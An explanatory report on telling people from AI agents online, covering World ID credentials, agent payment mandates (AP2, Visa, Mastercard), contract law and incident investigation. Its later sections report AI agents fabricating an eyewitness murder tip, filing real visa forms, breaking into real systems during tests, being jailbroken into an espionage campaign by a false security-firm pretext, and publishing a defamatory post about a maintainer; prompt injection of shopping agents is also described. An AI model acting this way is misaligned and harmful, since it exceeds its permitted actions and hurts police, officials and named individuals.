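Large platforms have begun to use World ID, mostly as an option. Tinder is extending a Japanese pilot to the United States, where users can prove that a real person is behind a profile. DocuSign is testing it for electronic signatures. Zoom made it available to business customers on 18 October 2026. According to Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, the Zoom version compares the face image from the Orb, a new selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears on the participant's picture.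 Torpey also notes that two of the first financial firms to adopt World ID, or their crypto arms, had bought World's cryptocurrency, so their adoption is weak evidence that the product works. Other platforms rely on older checks. X, for example, has required a unique phone number from people who write its Community Notes.

### What regulators objected to

Regulators have acted against World in several countries, for two main reasons. One is that it paid people in cryptocurrency to be scanned. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete its biometric data because it had used such payments to obtain consent. The Philippine privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order that October on similar grounds.

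The other is how much data it collects and keeps. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In December 2024 the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2024), which had investigated the company since April 2023, announced that users must be able to have their iris data erased. In its full decision, the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to erase iris codes it had stored since July 2023 to compare with those of new applicants.

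The Bavarian order affects the core of the design because World needs some record of earlier irises to enforce one credential per person. Someone whose record was erased could presumably enrol again. World has appealed and, according to Biometric Update, wants the court to decide whether its privacy technology makes the data anonymous under EU law, in which case the right to erasure wouldn't apply. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that the company says it keeps no central database of individuals and can't read the encrypted identities.

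PPC Land reports that Spain's regulator issued a formal warning on 13 February 2026, days before World planned to relaunch in Barcelona. The warning was neither a fine nor a finding that World had broken the law, but World postponed the relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

### A person enrolled, but is that person acting now?

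A personhood credential shows that a person once satisfied the issuer and that someone or something now has access to the private key. If a complaint about bins came from a resident's account with such a credential, the credential would be equally valid whether the resident typed the complaint or an agent sent it from the resident's phone while the resident slept.

The key can end up in other hands if a thief takes the phone, or if the holder sells the credential or lends it for a fee. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" wherever a website lets one credential verify unlimited accounts. People would pass the check and then hand each account to an AI system, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent. Limiting the number of accounts makes this more expensive, because each account uses up part of a real person's allowance. But a holder can still give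 their one dating profile to an agent and have it deceive people. Adler and colleagues accept this, and argue that a single profile does less damage than hundreds.

Repeating the check helps against some of these problems. If credentials expire after 90 days and a thief takes one at a random moment, the thief can use it for 45 days on average. If the holder must match a stored face image every 24 hours, the average falls to 12 hours. A buyer also loses access at the next check unless the seller comes back to pass it, so selling a credential outright becomes less attractive than renting it out, where the seller stays available and takes a payment for each check.

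Neither measure helps when the holder is willing to lend out the account. Someone who lends an account to a spammer can pass a face check each morning and let software run the account for the rest of the day. World ID for Zoom has a similar gap because one successful check keeps the badge active on the account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend that to 30 days. A colleague who sees the badge on day 29 can tell only that the right person passed a face check four weeks earlier.

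Checking at the moment of the action closes most of that gap. If the council asked for a face match when someone pressed "submit", it would know that the enrolled resident was there. It still wouldn't know whether the resident had read the complaint or approved it out of habit. Frequent checks also create a risk that a dishonest website will ask for a photo of a passport while pretending to renew a credential. Adler and colleagues think some issuers will prefer short expiry dates, because re-checking people without learning more about them is hard.

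A website has to go back to monitoring behaviour to detect what happens between checks. Adler and colleagues suggest, for example, looking for accounts that are active at all hours. This could expose a careless operator, but it brings back the errors of behavioural detection that the credential was supposed to avoid.

### Lending a credential to an agent on purpose

World also lets people openly share their credential with software. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, describes the March launch of AgentKit, which connects an agent to a verified person. Unchained reports that people can now link a World ID to agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw by generating an API key, a code that identifies the user's software to a service.

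Instructions from Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers for agents to use, show how much of the proof reaches a website. The person registers once, which links the agent's digital wallet to an Orb-verified human in a public register. Before each browsing session, the agent signs a short message with the wallet's key. Browserbase checks that the message hasn't expired, works out which wallet signed it and looks the wallet up in the register. If the checks pass, the agent gets a "Verified" browser for the whole session.

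The website receives neither the wallet address nor the World ID. It can only detect a verified browser from Browserbase, so its operator has to rely on Browserbase's assurance that a person is behind it. That person last had to act when they registered, which might have been months ago. An agent that fails the check still gets an ordinary browser.

Under this arrangement, a service that checks the proof itself could count one person's 500 agents as one customer and ban them together. Adler and colleagues see this as a way to hold a principal responsible without learning the principal's name. But the proof doesn't distinguish an agent that followed an exact instruction from one that decided on its own to file a complaint. Okta and Vercel, which supply login and web-hosting services, are working with World on a proof that a real person approved a particular action by an AI system, which would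 be more informative for attribution.

### Exclusion, anonymity and power

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A credential that depends on government papers would exclude many of them, especially refugees. Adler and colleagues therefore recommend several kinds of issuer, including ones that use biometrics, which nearly everyone can provide. They also recommend that websites offer the credential as an option for extra features instead of requiring it for basic access.

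The second reply is less convincing, because another part of their argument undermines it. They expect voluntary verification of agents to work because honest principals will verify, and people will then distrust any agent whose principal hasn't. The same reasoning applies to human users. Once most people on a forum have a badge, readers may treat everyone else as a probable bot, and the badge would then be optional in name only. They acknowledge that readers might discount posts by people without credentials, but offer no remedy.

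Cryptography can answer part of the objection about anonymity. A well-designed credential reveals less than the phone number that many sites already demand, and an official who seized both the issuer's and the website's records couldn't use the credential to identify a dissident. But the dissident has to believe that before speaking freely, and few people can check a zero-knowledge proof themselves. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics, or keep the necessary equipment out of the country.

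An issuer could also abuse its power by creating fake people for its own purposes or favouring certain websites, and it might become less trustworthy under new management. Users can lose support because of a dispute that doesn't involve them. Rijo (2026), in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain*, reports that the identity company Yoti withdrew its app from Spain in September after a €950,000 fine over biometric data. Existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates.

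The designers respond with outside audits, open-source code and competition between issuers. Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, says that in its system "everything is open source and auditable". Published code lets experts find mistakes in the design, but it can't prove that a particular Orb is running that code. Adler and colleagues accept that publishing a device's plans doesn't fully settle whether its hardware can be trusted.

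Torpey also raises a conflict of interest, since one of Altman's companies makes fake video easier to produce and another sells proof that a person is real. Several of the people who wrote *Personhood credentials* worked at OpenAI, and a member of World's parent company helped explain the technology to them. The paper discloses this and says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system. Its technical argument doesn't depend on who made it, but readers may want to give less weight to its claims about how urgent the problem is.

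### Fake students in California's community colleges

California's community colleges admit almost anyone, teach many classes online and pass on government aid to students. They have to verify people at a distance, and fraudsters take advantage of this by enrolling invented or stolen identities, doing enough work to look like students and collecting the aid.

The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the colleges had counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments. On those figures, nearly one in five fraudulent applications got past screening. The counts include only the cases that colleges recognised.

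In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged five people over a larger fraud of this kind. According to The EDU Ledger's *Operation Ghostbusters* (2026), the scheme used stolen American identities, automated coursework with AI, and moved more than $200 million in student aid abroad. KFBK News Radio's *DOJ’s ‘Operation Ghostbusters’ Takes Aim At Massive Student Aid Scam* (2026) puts the number of fake student accounts at over 830,000. If both figures cover the same accounts, the average is about $240 each, far below a typical grant, so most of the accounts probably never received any aid. Such a scheme is profitable only if each extra account costs very little.

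A check that only compares a name and date of birth with official records can't detect a stolen identity, because the records are real. Automated coursework also gets around an older safeguard, which was a teacher noticing that a student never handed anything in.

In June 2025 the US Department of Education told colleges to check the identity documents of some first-time aid applicants, in person or on a live video call. A year later, The College Fix's *Trump admin caught $150 million in fraudulent student loans in past months* (2026) reported the results of the wider federal effort. The $150 million total is hard to interpret because the amount caught can rise when checks improve or when fraud increases. It also doesn't show how much fraud went undetected, or how many real students gave up because they couldn't produce the right document.

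Tighter checks haven't ended enrollment fraud. O'Connor and McWhinney (2026) report in *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction* that a college district near San Diego called in law enforcement and moved some online classes into classrooms. Requiring attendance in person is a far stronger check than any online one, because a ring with thousands of stolen names can't send thousands of people to class every week. It is also the check that most burdens students who chose an online class because of a job, a child or a disability.

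A personhood credential would raise the ring's costs, but its privacy protection could hide repeat enrolments from California's 116 colleges. If each college counted as a separate website, a single accomplice could enrol at all of them under unrelated pseudonyms, and the colleges couldn't discover this by comparing nullifiers. To prevent this, they would have to count as one website, for instance by checking the credential in a shared statewide application. Aid offices need a student's legal name, so a government wallet would probably suit them better. Neither the credential nor the wallet would detect a real student who enrols honestly and then leaves every assignment to an agent.

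## Attributing payments and other binding transactions

A council that receives a complaint may want to know whether a resident decided to send it. If the resident also pays £40 for an extra bin collection, the council needs to know whether the account holder authorised the payment, but it matters much less whether the resident or an agent pressed "pay".

Banks have usually answered that question indirectly. They check a password, card number or one-time code, assume that only the account holder has it, and treat the payment as the account holder's. That assumption fails when an agent has the same access. An agent that works in the resident's browser, where the card details are saved, and can read the resident's text messages can enter the card number, wait for the bank's code and type it in. Every check passes, even if the agent booked the extra collection without being asked or because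 a malicious web page tricked it.

*Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. To show that the shopper authorised the payment, the bank would need to know that the shopper gave the agent access, told it to buy something, and set terms that this purchase meets.

### One purchase under AP2

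The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a set of rules for recording the missing instruction. Its central element is the *mandate*, a signed record of what a person has allowed an agent to buy or do. The first version had separate mandates for the instruction, the basket and the payment. Version 0.2 reorganised them into checkout and payment mandates, each either *open* (a set of limits) or *closed* (one exact purchase).

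| What it records | First version | Version 0.2 | Who signs in version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Intent mandate | Open checkout and payment mandates | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves |
| The basket | Cart mandate | Closed checkout mandate | The shop signs the basket. The user signs the mandate if present, and otherwise the agent does |
| The payment | Payment mandate | Closed payment mandate | The user if present, and otherwise the agent |

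An example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. If the user won't be there when that happens, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. They name the shoes, the acceptable shops, a maximum payment of $100 and an expiry time. They also contain the agent's public key, so that no other software can use them.
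2. A *trusted surface*, a screen that runs ordinary code and no language model, shows the terms to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
3. The price falls to $95. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed copy of it.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's signed basket, which ties the payment to those shoes.
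5. The agent sends the payment mandates to a *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet. The provider compares the $95 payment with the $100 limit and releases a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the basket against the permitted items and shops, and its payment processor checks the payment mandates again.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

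If the user is present, the agent shows them the finished basket and the user approves the closed mandates directly, so the purchase is the user's decision. If the agent signs the closed mandates under an open mandate, the agent chooses the purchase within limits that the user has approved. As with a delegation token, narrower limits leave the agent less to decide. The signatures can therefore distinguish an AI-assisted person from an autonomous agent, which none of the earlier checks could do reliably.

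In a dispute, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires whoever examines the records to verify both mandates, recalculate the hash of the shop's basket, and confirm that the payment mandate contains the same hash. Each receipt must also match the closed mandate it refers to. If these checks pass, the mandates are evidence of what the user and the companies saw. AP2 doesn't specify who must pay or how long anyone must keep these records.

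A missing mandate can also be informative. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related set of rules for shopping by agent, requires a shop to refuse any order without a checkout mandate if the shop and the agent's platform have both agreed to use them. If such an order is completed anyway, the shop broke the rules. Most shops have made no such agreement, so a missing mandate is usually uninformative.

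### What a signed mandate can miss

Under AP2, the user's signature may come from the agent's provider rather than from the user's own key. The provider can sign on the user's behalf if it obtains consent through a trusted surface and keeps the key away from the agent. This is simpler than giving every user a credential from a bank or another issuer, but the evidence of the user's approval then comes from the company whose agent is in dispute.

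In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar criticises AP2 for tying a purchase to a device instead of a person. A thief who can unlock the phone might be able to sign a valid mandate. AP2's first version acknowledged the risk of account takeover and relied on other evidence to detect it, such as an unusual login.

The agent also drafts the terms that the user approves. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. If the agent misunderstands the request and the user approves the terms without reading them, the mandate records the user's approval of something they didn't ask for.

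AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks an agent. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker and use ordinary code to enforce the limits. If the companies did their checks, a hijacked agent couldn't spend $140 under a $100 mandate, but it could still buy a bad pair of shoes for $99 if the mandate let it choose the pair.

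### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

The two largest card networks have built schemes that cover much the same steps. In October 2025, Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, to help shops recognise genuine shopping agents. The Defiant's *Visa rolls out AI agent shopping infrastructure globally* describes how Visa Intelligent Commerce, which includes the protocol, also handles card tokens, authentication and payment instructions.

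Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes the parts of the company's Agent Pay scheme. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to record the instruction. Verifiable Intent works alongside AP2, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

| Step | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the agent | Trusted Agent Protocol | Only verified agents can start a purchase |
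| Record the instruction | Payment instructions sent through Intelligent Commerce | Verifiable Intent, which records who authorised the agent and what it may buy |
| Approve the basket | Mandatory approval procedures in ChatGPT | The cardholder can require approval or let the agent buy within limits |
| Pay | A token in place of the card number | A token or virtual card with limits |
| Settle a dispute | Existing card rules | Existing card rules, with Verifiable Intent as evidence |

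At the end of 2025, Visa had completed hundreds of controlled agent purchases and predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to buy things by the 2026 holiday season. In June 2026, Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* reported that ChatGPT could pay with users' Visa cards at approved retailers. In July, Visa (2026) announced live purchases on the websites of participating European shops. Visa was still deploying Intelligent Commerce in September.

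On 17 September, Mastercard launched an option that gives an agent a virtual card and lets it buy things without asking the cardholder each time. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that cardholders can limit how much the agent spends and at which shops.

Surveys suggest that few people would let an agent buy without their approval. Sataua cites research for the payments company ACI Worldwide in which 7% of British and American fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant do so under conditions set in advance. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 37% of consumers would let agents authorise payments. In a survey by the payment processor Worldpay, 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase. The questions differed, and "complete a purchase" could include one that the shopper had just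 approved. If these answers predict behaviour, a person will still approve the final basket in most purchases made through agents.

The networks also need a way to share the instruction. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for card payments, has proposed services that would let the companies involved in a payment register and retrieve what the consumer authorised. A bank handling a dispute could then look up the instruction instead of asking the shop or the agent's provider for it.

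### A $140 pair of shoes

Suppose an American user tells an agent to buy shoes for under $100, and the agent buys a pair for $140 that the shop won't take back.

Under AP2 this purchase should fail. The open payment mandate allows at most $100 and the closed one is for $140, so the credential provider must refuse to release the token. If the payment goes through anyway, anyone comparing the two mandates can see that the agent exceeded its limit and that the credential provider and the payment processor failed to stop it.

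The shop may not be at fault, because in version 0.2 it receives the list of permitted items and shops but not the price limit, which is in the payment mandate sent to the payment companies. In the first version, the shop received the user's instruction, so it could have noticed the problem.

| Record | What it shows | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved a $100 limit | The agent and the payment companies ignored the limit | A payment company or the agent's provider, depending on their contracts |
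| The user approved a $150 limit | The payment was within the signed limit | The user, unless the agent's provider agrees to pay |
| The user approved the final $140 basket | The user accepted the agent's mistake | The user |
| No mandate | Someone used valid card details to pay $140 | Often the shop |

The last column is a prediction. AP2's first version includes a guide to the evidence in such cases, but the guide isn't binding, and each payment network sets its own rules. When Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an incorrect purchase, the company pointed to Verifiable Intent but didn't say who would pay.

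In the second row, the agent wrote a $150 limit in the mandate and the user didn't notice. Every signature is valid, and only the user's conversation with the agent shows that the limit should have been $100. The agent's provider probably holds the only full copy of that conversation.

Even a correctly recorded limit can be applied in a way the user didn't intend. The maximum covers the whole payment, so a $95 pair of shoes with $8 delivery would fail under a $100 limit, although the user may have meant only the price of the shoes. AP2's documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it in dollars and cents. If one company records 10000 as cents and another reads it as dollars, a $100 limit becomes a $10,000 one.

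Without a mandate, a dispute sets the user's word against a record of valid card details. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh calls this "a coin flip" and says card issuers tend to side with the cardholder. Suresh leads Worldpay's work on agent payments and argues on behalf of shops, which have an interest in more evidence. But the concern is reasonable, because a shopper who regrets a purchase could falsely blame an agent and the shop would have no way to disprove it.

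Existing card rules deal better with fraud than with misunderstood instructions. According to Suresh, the issuer generally bears the loss from a fraudulent payment if the agent authenticates properly. A misunderstood instruction is harder to deal with because the user did authorise the agent to buy something. American Express has promised to back card members' purchases by registered agents, but Suresh notes that this doesn't settle what the shop might lose.

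Liability also depends on the type of card. In the US, debit cards are covered by Regulation E. Its official commentary makes a consumer fully liable if they give someone a card or code and that person spends more than the consumer allowed. The consumer remains liable until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission. It isn't clear that software counts as a person under this rule. If it does, the user could lose the $140 under a rule written for relatives and colleagues. For credit cards, federal law caps liability for unauthorised use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if the person using the card had actual or apparent authority.

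A New York enforcement attorney has argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. The provider is usually in the best position to prevent such mistakes, and it can spread the cost across many users. But that rule would still require evidence of what the user told the software to do, and it would help little if the user had assembled the agent from free components.

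### When an agent's act binds its principal

The outcome of a card dispute determines who gets the money back, but whether there was a purchase at all is a question of contract law. In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Section 14 covers contracts made by software. In the version published by the Maine Legislature, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably make binding purchases under this section. The user therefore can't cancel the shoe order just by saying they never saw it.

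Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. This can be proved in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A password that only the user could know was once good evidence, but it is weaker evidence if an agent can enter it. A mandate signed after a fingerprint check is much stronger evidence. Under the official comments, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agents, so the shop doesn't have to prove that the user pressed the button.

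Neither section explains what happens when software goes beyond its instructions, but the law on human agents offers one answer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that an agent with actual authority, express or implied, can bind its principal. "Buy two tickets up to $400 each" gives express authority with a clear limit. "Order my regular groceries every Sunday" implies some freedom to choose substitutes. If a user sets an express $100 limit and the software buys a $140 pair of shoes, the user might not be bound, unless the user's own conduct led the shop to reasonably believe the software had authority to buy them.

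Courts had not yet applied those principles to autonomous AI when the firm wrote this in October 2025. An alternative is to treat the software as a tool, in which case the user is responsible for what it does and the idea of exceeding authority doesn't apply. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated the shopping agent as a tool, but only in deciding who had accessed a computer, not who had made a contract.

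People disagreed about this before the 1999 act passed. TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* describes a memorandum to the act's drafters that would have attributed software's operations to the user but allowed defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin are stricter, arguing that contract law depends on what people outwardly do, so someone who deploys an AI contracting agent can't escape a deal by saying they didn't know what it did. This rule gives shops certainty and gives users a reason to supervise their agents, but it makes users pay for errors they often can't foresee or prevent.

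The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

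Under that provision, the user's case over the shoes depends on what information the shop received. A shop that received the $100 instruction should have known that the user didn't expect to pay $140, but one that received only a list of permitted items had no reason to suspect a mistake. AP2's newer design gives shops less private information about their customers, and may also make it easier for shops to enforce a mistaken purchase.

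In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had breached its contract by doing so. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. This test works for a bot with a fixed script but is harder to apply to an agent whose maker and user may both be unable to predict its choices.

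Payments are also an easy case because software can compare a $140 payment with a $100 limit. An agent might also accept a tenancy, cancel an insurance policy or apply for a benefit, and an instruction such as "get me a fair deal" contains no limit that software can check. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) considers early payment schemes promising but doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health, housing or complaints.

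### Blockchain payments

On a blockchain, the owner of an address pays by signing a transaction with a private key. Anyone can verify from the signature which key was used to authorise the payment, but the public record doesn't show who holds that key. If the payment was a mistake, there is usually no bank that can reverse it.

Investigators can sometimes link Bitcoin addresses to a common owner. If one payment draws money from three addresses, it needs valid signatures for all three, so one person or company probably controls them. Some privacy services defeat this method by combining strangers' payments into one transaction. Even a correct link shows only who shares control of the addresses, not whether a person or that person's agent made the payment, since both can use the same keys.

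Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer tried to distinguish people from software in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain* (2024). They collected 133 addresses used by people and 137 used by bots, and their best classifier labelled 83% of addresses correctly. If it were equally accurate for both groups and bots made up 10% of addresses, only about 35% of the addresses it flagged as bots would belong to bots. The study looked for financial bots, not AI agents specifically, so a flag wouldn't show whether a language model or a fixed script chose the payment.

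A mandate could add a record of the user's instruction, which the blockchain lacks, and an investigator could compare that instruction with the payment. AP2's documentation includes a sample autonomous purchase that uses x402, a protocol for paying over the web, often in cryptocurrency. PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the cryptocurrency company Circle and the identity company Proof announced a demonstration of identity and payment protocols working together for agents. However, a thief who steals a key and pays directly has no reason to attach a mandate.

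## Reconstructing who did what after an incident

A payment mandate helps in a dispute because someone signed it before anything went wrong. Most online actions have no such signed record, so an investigator has to reconstruct events from whatever other records people and machines happened to keep.

Suppose the bin complaint also accuses a named refuse collector of demanding cash. The collector denies it. The resident tells the council that an agent wrote the email and that nobody in the house saw it before it was sent. The council now needs to know who decided to accuse its employee, though it had little need to know who decided to complain about a missed collection.

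### The order of work

1. Preserve what is already visible. The council should save the email in its original format, including the routing details that a printout leaves out. For a public post, it should save the page, its address, its edit history and the exact time, with the time zone.
2. Identify the account and the infrastructure behind it, such as the email provider, the hosting company and the network address. A fingerprint or an agent ID may also reveal which company's agent it was.
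3. Ask the operator and the AI company to keep their logs, and then to hand over the relevant part. A request that gives the account, the time and the text is much easier to answer than a general one.
4. Put the instructions and the actions on one timeline, and look for the instruction, if there is one, that led to the accusation.

Delay can lead to lost evidence, because operators abandon agents quickly and then have little reason to keep their files. *Form Without Function* found that on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped posting and commenting before the end of a 40-day collection period.

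| Record | What it can show | Who holds it | How an investigator can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server log and original message | What arrived, when and from which address | The recipient | The recipient already has it |
| Account records | Who registered, who pays and where logins came from | Email provider, platform or host | Police demand or court order |
| Instructions, settings and action log | What the operator asked for and what the software did | The operator | Consent, a search warrant or disclosure in a lawsuit |
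| Prompts and outputs | What the model received and wrote | The AI company, if the model ran on its servers | The user's own export, a warrant or a court order |

The power to make a service release its records varies by country. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets investigators use a subpoena to get a subscriber's name, payment details and connection times, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of messages. They can also require a service to preserve its records for 90 days, and extend that once. The act generally bars a service from giving message contents to private litigants, who have to demand them from the account holder instead. Congress passed the act decades before AI agents based on language models existed, so lawyers can argue about how it applies to an agent's logs.

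A council in Wales could ask the High Court for a Norwich Pharmacal order, which makes a third party that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, disclose information such as the wrongdoer's identity. Enforcing the order against an AI company in California may be slow. The resident can often get the same conversation much faster by exporting their chat history. A refusal to do so would be worth noting, though the resident may have private reasons.

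A court can compel the release of a log only if someone has kept it. In 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The council would have to act before the ordinary deletion date.

### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to generate example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Sinkewicz's *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (2026) describes the tip as a made-up eyewitness account.

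The developer held the deciding evidence. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. CBS News, in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, reports that Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. Officers then searched the tip records and found it. Without that notice, they would have had no particular reason to connect the spam tip with an AI company's test.

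In this case, it is unusually clear which decisions were the model's. Anthropic was the operator, so it had both the model's instructions and a record of its actions, and its account is credible because it embarrasses the company. People set the general activity, and the model decided to invent a witness. But people had also told the model to perform tasks on real websites, so the company is still responsible for the test.

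Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action. The company withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's police spoke publicly about one incident, so outsiders can compare their account with Anthropic's, but Anthropic's is the only account outsiders have of the unnamed cases.

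In another case, Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). Cross reports that a White House task force responded by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised agent behaviour. Such a duty would help recipients who, like the Philadelphia police, don't know there is anything to ask about.

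Even a company that holds the logs may fail to find an incident in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The company first had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

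Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first search, but it still depends on whether the first pass flagged the right transcripts and whether Claude accurately judged models like itself. If a company tells the council it found nothing, the council should ask which records it searched and how.

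### Anthropic's report on a hacking campaign

When an outsider misuses a commercial model, the AI company may see the instructions before the victim notices anything. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025, describes a case that the company detected through its own accounts that September. Anthropic attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them.

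Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each operation. The attackers had told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm carrying out defensive tests.

The percentage measures how much of the hands-on work the model carried out, not its share of the decisions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, so they decided on the campaign even if software chose most of the individual actions within it. The model's true share of the work would be lower if the attackers did some of it with other tools on their own computers, because the company could count only what appeared in Claude's logs.

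Critics complained that outsiders couldn't check the report's claims. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own systems). Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some people outside the company presumably saw more than it published. But readers can't use the public report to test the 80–90% estimate or the link to a state.

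Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which first described thousands of requests per second, to say thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction matters because speed was part of the argument that people couldn't have done the work by hand. Several requests per second still points to software, but that software could be a fixed script rather than an AI agent.

An AI company has mixed interests in such a case, because a dramatic incident suggests that its model is powerful and its monitoring works, but also that its safeguards failed. The company admits in the report that Claude sometimes invented login details or overstated what it had found, which makes the report more believable. But the critics' complaint seems right about the autonomy estimate in particular, because only the company has the account logs, which are the best evidence for that estimate.

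### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping.

At first, the only evidence was public traces. Willison (2026) noted that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the profile had a string of crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw, the open-source agent. He took the reply as a sign of considerable autonomy. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more cautious, calling the author an "alleged AI agent" and recalling how much human activity on Moltbook had passed for AI behaviour. It also reported that Ars Technica's coverage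 of the case contained quotations made up by AI, which is a good reason to save original posts rather than rely on reports about them.

The operator then came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software on its own. He ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, gave it its own accounts and switched between several AI models. He apologised to Shambaugh and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication.

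If that is true, an autonomous agent decided to publish the attack. If the operator had sent it one line telling it to write about Shambaugh, the post would be the work of a person using AI, though it could be word for word the same. The operator gives the version in which he is less to blame, but he also admits that he left an agent unsupervised with the means to publish, which he might have preferred to hide.

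Shambaugh's own reconstruction suggests that the account was automated. He found that it had been active day and night for more than two days, and that the attack appeared early in that period. One person could hardly have kept that up by hand, but someone could still have sent the agent a single instruction in seconds.

Shambaugh also published the file that the operator said had set the agent's personality. It included directions to have strong opinions and not to back down when right. It contained no order to attack anyone, but it made a hostile reply to a rejection more likely, so the dispute is partly about what counts as an instruction. The operator supplied the file and could have edited it before sharing it.

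The operator's messages to the agent between the rejection and the post could settle the question. Using several models makes those messages harder to assemble, because no single AI company would necessarily hold the whole exchange. A court could order the code-hosting site to disclose the account's login records, which might identify the operator but wouldn't contain his instructions. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) files the case under a heading in which the agent "allegedly" published the post, and that caution still seems appropriate.

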